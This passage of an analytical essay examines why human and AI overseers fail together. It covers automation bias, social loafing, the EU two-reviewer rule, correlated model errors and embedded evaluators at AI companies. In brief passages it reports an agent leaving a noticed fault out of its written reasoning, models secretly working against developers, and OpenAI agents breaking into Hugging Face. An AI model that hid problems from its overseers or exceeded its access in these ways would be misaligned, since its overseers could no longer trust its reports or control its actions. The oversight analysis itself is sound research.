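The brain-weighted vote recovered a good part of the performance lost to the AI's mistakes. Baker and colleagues had predicted that it would also match the best individual, but it did not. That benchmark is demanding, since a team would learn who its best member was only afterwards.

The same published scores imply that when the AI was right, the brain-weighted vote was right about 96% of the time, three points below the majority vote. On these figures, it beats a majority vote only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in ten. A team with a more reliable assistant would lose accuracy overall, though it might accept the loss if the AI's rare mistakes were very harmful. Combining brain signals with stated confidence avoided most of this trade-off and did best across all trials.

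Baker and colleagues report that the brain-weighted vote beat the majority with a t-statistic of 244.7, but that figure overstates how certain the result is. They draw on more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, yet each operator belongs to 11,440 of the 24,310 possible teams of eight, so the teams overlap heavily. The AI was wrong in 17% of about 150 trials in the dark, or about 26 occasions, and the evidence consists of 17 people's responses to those occasions. Another 17 people, or another 26 objects, might have given a noticeably different score, and simulating more teams would not reduce that uncertainty.

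Baker and colleagues trained the classifiers on some trials and tested them on others, but they then describe applying each person's finished classifier to all of that person's valid trials. If those included trials it was trained on, the 68.3% is too high.

They attribute the result to a "Truth Signal". Among operators who followed the wrong advice, activity at the back of the head still differed between targets and non-targets about a quarter of a second after the marker appeared. They conclude that the visual part of the brain had identified the object correctly before the operators followed the AI's advice. However, whenever the AI was wrong, every target had a blue marker and every non-target a red one, so a brain that responded only to the colour would also have shown a difference. This casts more doubt on the explanation than on the score, because a classifier that read only the colour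 would have repeated the AI's mistakes.

### The 2026 follow-up

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, tested 23 people on a similar drone task. This time they tested the classifier on people whose recordings were not in its training data, which removes the doubt about training. The classifier used only EEG that ended a tenth of a second before each button press. The study describes no AI advice, so it does not retest the finding about a shared wrong cue.

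In the dark, people were right 77.6% of the time, so a program that labelled every decision "correct" would have scored about 78%. The classifier judged 61.4% of the decisions correctly, which the researchers compared with 50% and found significantly better than chance. It recognised 64.8% of correct decisions and 46.3% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two figures, is about 56%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions.

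| | Decision was right | Decision was wrong | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels it "correct" | 503 | 120 | 81% |
| Classifier labels it "wrong" | 273 | 104 | 72% |
| All decisions | 776 | 224 | 78% |

If the classifier labels Karim's decision "wrong", the chance that he was right falls only from 78% to 72%. Fifty per cent is also too low a baseline for the classifier's accuracy. A program that ignored the EEG and labelled 62% of decisions "correct" at random, about the same share as the classifier did, would be right 57% of the time.

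Even so, weak signals from several people can add up. Baker and colleagues looked at trials on which a simulated team was tied or within one vote of a tie, where weights are most likely to matter. In the dark, brain weighting picked the right answer in 57.2% of these trials for teams of two and 88.2% for teams of 16. In daylight it made decisions much worse, with accuracy falling towards 10% as teams grew to eight. People were right 93.8% of the time in daylight, so the classifier had few errors to learn from and detected only 12.3% of errors.

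The rise to 88.2% is larger than adding up weak signals would explain. If a right member's signal outscores a wrong member's 57.2% of the time, and signals are independent, eight right members should outscore eight wrong ones about 70% of the time. Part of the difference may be that larger teams tie on different trials. Two people tie whenever they disagree, but only a few very contentious objects can split a team of 16 evenly. Baker and colleagues do not report how many such objects there were, and 500 simulated teams may have voted repeatedly on the same handful.

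Those contentious objects were disproportionately targets. If the classifier tended to favour people who had answered "target", it would break most ties correctly without identifying who had seen the object better. Such a bias could also explain the daylight result, because a classifier with no information should score about 50% on ties, not 10%. Comparing brain weighting with a rule that always breaks ties in favour of "target" would be a simple check, but the study does not include one.

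Asking people how sure they were worked better than using their brain signals. Weighting by stated confidence settled 99.4% of ties correctly for teams of 16 in the dark, and 94.3% for teams of eight in daylight. Baker and colleagues reply that people can state their confidence only after deciding, while the brain signal is available before they press the button. That could matter to someone who has 2.5 seconds to identify an object, but it is of little use to Ruth, who may spend a day on a software change and can easily add a sentence about how sure she is.

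In the 2025 study, by contrast, stated confidence did worse than brain signals when the AI was wrong. Both findings could be true if a misleading cue distorts people's sense of how sure they are, as contact may have done in the polar-bear pairs. The case for reading reviewers' brains therefore depends on situations where something has misled them all, and the follow-up did not create such a situation.

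### Which kind of independence this recovers

Since the operators worked apart, the brain signals could only add independence from one shared source, the AI's advice. In the drone task, every operator had the object in front of them. If an operator's brain registered a target but the operator then deferred to a blue marker, an early signal might preserve an observation that the operator left out of the final answer.

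Most of the common sources of error that worry a review team are different. If Ruth, Karim and Ingrid never learned to think about dropped connections, their brains won't register the double charge, so a classifier has nothing to find. The fault also doesn't appear at a particular moment, unlike an object appearing over a landscape. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested these systems on two-way judgements about things people see, often under time pressure, and that many real decisions are not like that.

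A classifier can also be a common source of error. In the follow-up, the classifier for each participant learned from all the other participants, so nearly the same classifier judged every member of a team. If it is biased toward one answer, it pushes every member's weight in the same direction. This may have happened in the daylight teams, which got worse with more members.

A simpler way to stop an AI's mistakes from spreading is to hide its answer until people have given theirs. Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, asked ten people to find a face in pictures of crowds and counted a face-recognition program's answer as one more vote. The program was right more often than the average person (84.4% compared with 72.3%) but found fewer of the target faces (41.7% compared with 56.9%). Nobody saw the program's answers, so its misses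 could not cause people to miss faces too. Groups that combined people, EEG weighting and the program were more accurate than the program alone or equally large groups of unassisted people. The 2025 drone study had no condition in which operators answered before seeing the AI's marker, so it can't show whether EEG recovers anything that having operators answer first would not.

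## Studies of pairs and groups who monitor an automated system

The drone operators misled by an AI were all working alone. In cockpits and control rooms, two people often watch the same machine, on the assumption that one will notice what the other misses. Psychologists tested this assumption more than 20 years ago, using machines much simpler than today's AI systems.

### Pairs in a simulated cockpit

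Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared pairs of students with students working alone, looking at two kinds of error an automated aid can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid doesn't announce it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction although other instruments contradict it.

In the study Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. The automated aid usually announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

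In an earlier experiment, 80 students did this task alone, half of them with the aid and half without. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 events compared with 84, but the aid made the same six events harder for everyone who relied on it.

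The later experiment had 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

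The experiment was large enough to reveal a large benefit from working in pairs. If one student misses about 31% of unannounced events and a partner's misses are independent, both will miss about 9.5%, or 0.6 of the six events, which is almost 1.3 fewer than one student would miss alone. Judging by how much the scores varied, the margin of error on the difference between pairs and individuals was about 0.7 events. The experiment therefore rules out a benefit close to that of an independent second observer, but not a small benefit.

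The pairs had some disadvantages that reviewers don't necessarily have. The co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and could act on a suspicion only by persuading the pilot to press a button, whereas each of the shop's reviewers can flag a fault directly.

Skitka also tested why people follow wrong instructions. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one. With the conflicting gauge readings in front of them, they had no overall bias towards the computer. This suggests that people in the cockpit task followed wrong instructions mainly because they didn't check the gauges. If so, a second person helps only by checking the gauges.

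Warning students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't help them notice unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

Professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as further evidence that crews do no better than individuals. But according to Skitka's report, the companion study with pilots had no comparison group flying alone. That study can show that pilots in pairs still make these errors, but not whether a pilot flying alone would have made more.

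### Checking less because a colleague is checking too

Skitka and colleagues didn't measure how often each member of a pair looked at the instruments, so the second person might have looked and missed the problem, or might not have looked at all. Psychologists already had reason to suspect that the second person hadn't looked, because people often make less effort in a group than alone, which is known as social loafing. In a 1989 study that Skitka describes, groups of three who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

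Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to do three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to supervise an automatic system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To check a diagnosis fully, a person had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds. The system made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes.

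Half of the participants believed they alone were responsible for this job. The rest met a partner who would check the same diagnoses at the next workstation. A partition separated them, they couldn't talk, and neither would learn what the other had found. The researchers told them that only the team's performance counted.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
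| Person with a partner | 84.6 | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 125.0 | 87% |
| Two people who each check as much as a person alone, if independent | 137.0 | 95% |

The first three rows are measured averages, and the last is calculated from the first. People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses. The difference was statistically significant and fairly large, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations. It also grew with time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Yet people with partners did not report being less motivated.

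Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125.0 and 112.3 wasn't statistically significant. The sample is too small to support so strong a conclusion, and their averages suggest that the pairs kept about half of the benefit they would have had at full effort. The analysis also appears to count each pair's score twice, once for each member, which would make the uncertainty larger than the published test implies. Since the automatic system never failed during the experiment, the study could measure how often people checked but not how many failures they would catch.

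Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the job and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than those of people working alone. When people sharing the job expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and two people did better than one.

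Reduced effort is therefore a third route to joint failure, alongside coupling and common sources. It needs no exchange of verdicts, and it can leave the overseers' errors independent. Suppose Ruth and Karim each miss 20% of faults when working alone, but 40% when each knows that the other will look. The chance that both miss a fault rises from 4% to 16%. Ruth's misses still don't predict Karim's, so a team that looked only for correlated errors would find nothing wrong. The chemical-plant data fit this pattern, since partners failed together because each did less, with no sign that they tended to skip the same checks. If they had skipped checks independently, about 119 diagnoses would have been checked by at least one partner, and the actual figure was slightly higher, at 125.

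Hiding overseers' verdicts from each other doesn't solve the problem. A second reader of mammograms who can't see the first reader's verdict still knows that there is a first reader, and the problem occurred in the chemical plant even though the partners couldn't see each other's work.

If each of the shop's three reviewers found 25% fewer faults, their individual catch rates would fall from 80% to 60%. Together they would catch 93.6% of faults instead of 99.2%, so eight times as many would get past all three. They would still do much better than Ruth alone. A pair would do worse than one fully diligent reviewer only if each member's rate fell from 80% to below about 55%.

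Results may differ for larger groups. Cymek and colleagues describe Scott Sagan's 2004 argument, made about guards at nuclear sites, that adding people can eventually make a system less reliable. This could happen, for example, if each additional reviewer made every reviewer, including the new one, 15% less likely to flag a given fault.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that each flags the fault | Chance that at least one does |
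|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 25.6% | 90.7% |
| 13 | 11.4% | 79.2% |

In this example, the catch rate peaks at four or five reviewers, and thirteen do worse than one. Nobody has shown that effort keeps falling at a steady rate, as the example assumes, and the cockpit and chemical-plant experiments tested no more than two people together. But the table shows how little an extra reviewer adds once people rely on each other, even if their errors never become correlated.

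Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy, but someone must know which faults each reviewer should have found, so in practice a team would have to plant some. Gaube and colleagues recommend giving each overseer explicit tasks and responsibilities. If Ruth alone is responsible for the retry code, she can't leave it to Karim. But dividing the work to prevent loafing also removes the second check, so nobody will catch what Ruth misses.

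### Groups that receive AI advice

The cockpit and chemical-plant studies used aids that signaled simple events. More recent studies have given people predictions or worked answers from AI systems and let them talk to each other, but few such studies exist so far. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju observe that most research on AI assistance has looked at individuals, although people often make decisions together.

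Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Some people decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom in groups of three and had to reach a unanimous answer. Participants first practised on eight defendants and learned the right answers, so they could see that the program was often wrong. They then judged six more, earning 40 cents for each correct prediction.

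Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. One would expect this from a program that was right about only 56.7% of the defendants from whom the researchers drew the six cases. If a group followed both right and wrong predictions ten percentage points more often, it would gain about 5.7 correct answers per 100 cases and lose about 4.3.

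In the chat logs, people used the program's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain how this happened. The program's advice could therefore affect a group's decision twice. Groups whose members differed more in how they judged defendants followed the program less, but they weren't more accurate.

The comparison is flawed because chance did not entirely determine who worked in a group. People who waited more than five minutes for partners did the task alone instead. Groups also had to agree unanimously, which makes it hard to infer how often a team would catch errors. If each of three people would independently reject a wrong prediction 40% of the time, at least one would object in 78.4% of cases, but the group may still overrule that person. Greater reliance on wrong advice in the final answers therefore doesn't mean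 that fewer people noticed the error. When groups did overturn a wrong prediction, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite tendency. Their 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles, alone or in teams of four, with help from what looked like a chatbot but gave answers the researchers had written beforehand. These answers were right on the first nine puzzles, to win the students' trust, and wrong on six of the remaining ten.

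All the students first answered each puzzle privately. People working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and gave a final answer. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before they talked, and had two minutes to discuss it. Other teams talked for one minute and agreed on an answer before they saw the chatbot's, then had another minute to reconsider.

| | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 68.4% |
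| Individuals with the chatbot | 69.1% |
| Teams that talked before seeing its answer | 75.0% |
| Teams that saw its answer before talking | 78.9% |

Natali and colleagues measured automation bias by how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the chatbot gave bad advice. Teams did this less often than individuals. Teams that had agreed on an answer before getting the advice did it least, but they were also more inclined to reject correct advice, which may be why they performed slightly worse than the other teams. They also had only half as long to consider the advice, so agreeing beforehand may not fully explain their results.

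For the teams that talked first, combining members' private answers according to their confidence before any contact produced 38 errors in 76 attempts. Discussion reduced the errors to 32, and seeing the imperfect chatbot's answers reduced them to 19.

These figures come from six teams, according to the paper, although its statistics imply seven. The teams' lead over the chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. The recidivism experiment was much larger, and its researchers had registered their plan in advance, so it deserves more weight on the general question of whether groups resist wrong AI advice better than individuals.

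The two results may not conflict, however. The students committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the people judging defendants in groups saw the program's prediction from the start. The tasks also differed. One person can show the others that a solution to a logic puzzle is correct, but nobody can show that a defendant will not reoffend, so a person who doubts the program can offer little more than an opinion. Neither study tested these explanations, but both explanations fit experiments without AI, in which people copied less when they first answered privately and found demonstrable answers easier to defend.

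For the shop, this suggests that Ruth, Karim and Ingrid should each record a verdict before reading the AI reviewer's assessment. Discussion remains risky on questions that no test can settle, such as whether the coding agent's summary is honest, because the three may settle a disagreement by relying on the AI's own account.

### The EU rule that two people must confirm a match

Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The Act doesn't set the number of overseers for most such systems. The exception is Article 14(5), which bars anyone from acting on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance until two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

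Both people must confirm the match, so either can block it, just as a single flag can block a software change. This rule is sensible where a mistake could lead to action against the wrong person. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches will get past both. A majority vote or an arbitrator might let more through.

The rule can prevent only commission errors, in which people act on a wrong match. That limit is reasonable, since the rule's purpose is to protect people from mistaken identification. But if the system fails to recognise someone, it produces no match for the two reviewers to verify.

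At most, the word "separately" prevents the two people from influencing each other, and even that depends on how an organisation reads it. The word clearly requires two acts of verification, but it doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's decision. Two people might each compare the images while the second can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match. An organisation that wants to rule out copying would have to hide the first decision until the second is recorded.

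Common sources remain even then. Besides a poor image, the mere fact that the machine has found a match can mislead both reviewers.

The word also does nothing to maintain effort. Each reviewer knows that a colleague must also confirm a match, and may feel that a careless "yes" will do no harm. If this raised the share of false matches that each person confirms from 20% to 40%, both would confirm 16% of false matches even if their errors were independent. Adding the second reviewer would then have doubled the staff time but reduced the error rate only from 20% to 16%.

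The exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work may also leave some of the people with most to lose from a mistake without a second reviewer. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

An organisation could comply and make the second check more useful by mixing known false matches into the queue, having reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers, and telling each reviewer how many false matches they personally had caught. The planted cases would also show whether both reviewers tend to confirm the same false matches, which can't be learned from their confirmations of real matches.

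## Reviewers who share an AI assistant, evidence or an employer

Two people who confirm a face match in separate rooms both see the machine's answer before they begin. Overseers of AI systems can share much more than that without ever meeting. They may use the same AI assistant, read the same records, or depend on the same company for access and pay.

### One assistant for everyone

Suppose Ruth, Karim and Ingrid never talk, but each reads the AI reviewer's assessment before checking a change. Without the assessment, each would miss 20% of faults, independently of the others. The AI flags 90% of faults, and each reviewer misses 10% of those. It marks the other 10% as safe, and each reviewer misses 70% of those.

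| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth misses a fault | 20% | 16% |
| Ruth and Karim both miss it | 4% | 5.8% |
| All three miss it | 0.8% | 3.5% |

Every reviewer has improved, yet more than four times as many faults get past all three. If the shop judged the assistant only by each reviewer's results, it would keep the assistant and not notice that more faults were getting through.

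Blocking every change the AI flags barely helps, because most of the faults the reviewers miss are ones the AI has called safe. The share of faults that gets past everyone falls only to 3.4%. If the reviewers had decided before seeing the AI's assessment, it would be 0.08%, provided that the AI's misses were independent of theirs. That assumption is generous, since a fault that is hard for people to spot may well be hard for an AI too.

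Baker and colleagues' study of drone operators comes close to testing this with people. The operators worked alone but tended to err together when the same AI misled them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem attributes this to their adopting the assistant's assumptions. Neither study compared people who shared one assistant with people who used different ones, so neither shows how much the shop would gain by giving Karim a different model from Ruth's.

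### Why changing supplier may not be enough

A second model helps only if it fails on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. For each pair, it measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On questions with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

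Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built from a relative of the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. These two were wrong together on about 22% of all questions. Since they agreed even more often overall, each must have had an error rate of about 22%. Independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on only about 5% of questions. A team that bought the second model to check the first would have received almost the same answers.

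That pair is an extreme case, but in the paper more accurate models also generally made more similar errors. It is less clear what this means for a review team. The only wrong verdict on a faulty change is to approve it, so two reviewers who both fail always agree, and the catch rate depends on how often both fail.

A chance-adjusted measure comes closer to that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses one, which in its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers, is

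similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the models would agree based on their accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5, or (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), and they both fail on 5.5% of cases rather than 1%. According to Ghanem, the paper found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it.

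Some of this similarity may come from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it studied failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had failed 80% of the questions, independent errors would have left only about three that they all failed. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. The paper traced at least some of this agreement to flaws in the test. When the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to give the right answer and all be marked wrong. Faulty questions could therefore make accurate models' errors look more alike than they are, though they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

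Ghanem gives a reason to expect real overlap between AI systems from different suppliers. Two systems can share training data, an ancestor model, a training procedure, tools and instructions, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing supplier mostly changes the training procedure, and sometimes the ancestor, so both systems may still have been trained on much the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs in which nine models from several suppliers made broadly the same coding mistakes. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack.

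Mixing models does help. Ghanem reports that Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half the gain that independence would have allowed. The result depended much more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the instructions. The title of *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), suggests an even smaller benefit for panels of AI judges.

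The shop might gain more from a check that isn't a language model. A test that cuts the connection after the bank has taken the money doesn't depend on what any model has learned about typical payment code. But it finds only the kind of fault somebody designed it to find, and it doesn't check whether the instructions were right. If the shop's specification required the coding agent's program to retry every unconfirmed payment, the program might charge customers twice and still pass every check against that specification.

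### When everyone reads the same account

People who oversee AI agents often rely on the text in which an agent works out what to do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If the coding agent noticed the double charge but left it out of its written reasoning, Ruth, Karim and Ingrid can all read every word and still not learn of it.

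A team can reduce this risk by giving its members different evidence. Suppose an agent's written reasoning mentions 80% of the problems it has noticed, and a careful reader spots all of those. If Ruth and Karim both read the reasoning, they catch 80% between them, the same as one reader would. Now suppose Karim tests the code instead, without seeing the reasoning, and his tests reveal 60% of the problems, whether or not the agent mentioned them. He catches fewer problems than Ruth, but together they catch 92%, because they miss only the problems that the reasoning omits and the tests don't reveal.

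Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how they monitored AI internally. This evidence lets an evaluator see much more, but evaluators who all rely on one company's account will share any gaps in it.

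### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with tools like those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories.

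Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a broad role for the firm, including trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

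OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
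| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these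 limits as essential.

Giving evaluators separate assignments is much like having the shop's reviewers agree to read different parts of a change. More of the company gets examined, but fewer people examine each part. If Transluce overlooks a weakness in OpenAI's tests, nobody else is specifically assigned to find it. Apollo's and METR's assignments have some useful overlap, since Apollo asks whether training encouraged models to undermine oversight and METR searches for misbehaviour in one large training run. These are inferences from the assignments, because the evaluators have only just begun their work.

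### Better access and closer ties

Outside evaluators also share a blind spot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems such as the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because these problems arose much earlier in development. Ten outside laboratories testing the same finished model would all have missed them. Inside access can therefore remove a common source of error as well as create one. How much it removes depends on how far the access goes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

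Insiders may still depend on the company to tell them where to look. Apollo, for example, will receive the behaviours that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged. If the monitors missed something, evaluators who start from those flags may miss it too. METR's assignment partly addresses this, because METR can take its own samples from the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors did not catch.

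In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection has some force, but it combines two problems that need different remedies. Evaluators may miss a fault because they share the company's assumptions, or they may notice it and say too little because they fear losing access.

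METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence on the second problem. METR discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR's closeness to Anthropic did not stop it from publishing this disclosure. But the redactions make errors harder to catch, because METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and other evaluators who can't see it can't tell whether METR chose the right one.

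Evaluators also have ties to AI companies through funding and other support. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens (credit for using their models). Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unconditional donations from the personal holdings of AI company employees made up part of Transluce's 2025 revenue, with 32% coming from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

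None of these figures shows that two evaluators would miss the same fault, but even financially independent evaluators could. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate management, finances and technical work, as a long-standing engineering standard requires, and still use the same AI model. If Apollo and METR, for example, both used one model to search millions of lines of agents' reasoning, they could both miss the faults that the model misses.

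Evaluators can also carry a blind spot from one company to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect what it finds at both. But it can notice at one company a problem it first learned about at the other.

Shared methods would create a similar trade-off. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. A single set of tests would make the results comparable, but every evaluator would then miss whatever the tests left out. Evaluators could instead share a small set of known cases for comparison and use their own methods for everything else.

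### Measuring whether two reviewers are independent

Known cases are also the most direct way to measure independence. The shop could plant 200 faults in changes over a year without telling the reviewers which changes contain them. For each change, Ruth and Karim would each record a verdict alone, then read the AI reviewer's assessment and record a second verdict. Neither would see the other's answers.

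If Ruth and Karim miss faults independently, the expected number of faults they both miss is Ruth's misses multiplied by Karim's, divided by the total number of faults. The table gives invented results for a year in which the AI flagged 170 of the faults and marked the other 30 as safe.

| | Faults | Ruth misses | Karim misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
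| Before reading the AI's assessment | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| After reading it | 200 | 34 | 34 | 5.8 | 20 |
| After, where the AI flagged the fault | 170 | 12 | 12 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After, where the AI called the change safe | 30 | 22 | 22 | 16.1 | 19 |

A simple measure of independence is the number of actual joint misses divided by the number expected if the reviewers were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that their misses coincide more often than expected. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind, mainly for pairs in which an AI writes code and a person or machine checks it. For Ruth and Karim, the ratio is 1.5 before they read the assessment and about 3.5 afterwards. The assistant made each of them more accurate, but the pair's catch rate fell from 94% to 90%.

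Of the 20 faults that Ruth and Karim both missed, 19 were ones the assistant had called safe. Within each of the last two rows, they missed faults together only slightly more often than independent reviewers would have. Almost all of the correlation therefore comes from the assistant, so separating the reviewers further would achieve little.

Those 30 faults might simply have been harder for everyone, but the first verdicts can help test that. If Ruth missed eight of the 30 before reading the assessment and 22 afterwards, difficulty alone can't explain the change. If the shop also investigated every flag that either reviewer raised before or after reading the assessment, its catch rate could not fall below the original 94%. Recording a judgement first may itself reduce copying. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on a machine less often when they had to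 form their own view before seeing its answer.

Chance can easily produce a high ratio in a small test. Even with 200 faults, independent reviewers who each missed 40 would share 12 or more misses, rather than the expected eight, about 6% of the time, so the ratio of 1.5 is only weak evidence of a shared blind spot. With 20 faults and four misses each, independent reviewers would share at least two misses, a ratio of 2.5 or more, about 16% of the time.

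The choice of faults matters as much as the number. People can plant only faults they have thought of, so someone who took the same course as the reviewers will probably leave out the dropped connections that the reviewers overlook. The shop could ask outsiders to design some of the faults and reuse real ones that had reached customers. It could also compare how often reviewers miss planted faults with how often they miss faults the coding agent made itself. If Karim misses 15% of the planted faults and 30% of the agent's, he may share some of the agent's assumptions, perhaps because he reads its summaries. The true gap could be larger, because the shop can count only the agent's faults that somebody eventually found.

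AI companies could run a version of this test on their embedded evaluators. A company could train a model to misbehave in several known ways, give it to each evaluator separately, and record what each one found before they compared notes. Problems that nobody found would reveal blind spots the evaluators shared, even if they had different employers and rarely spoke.
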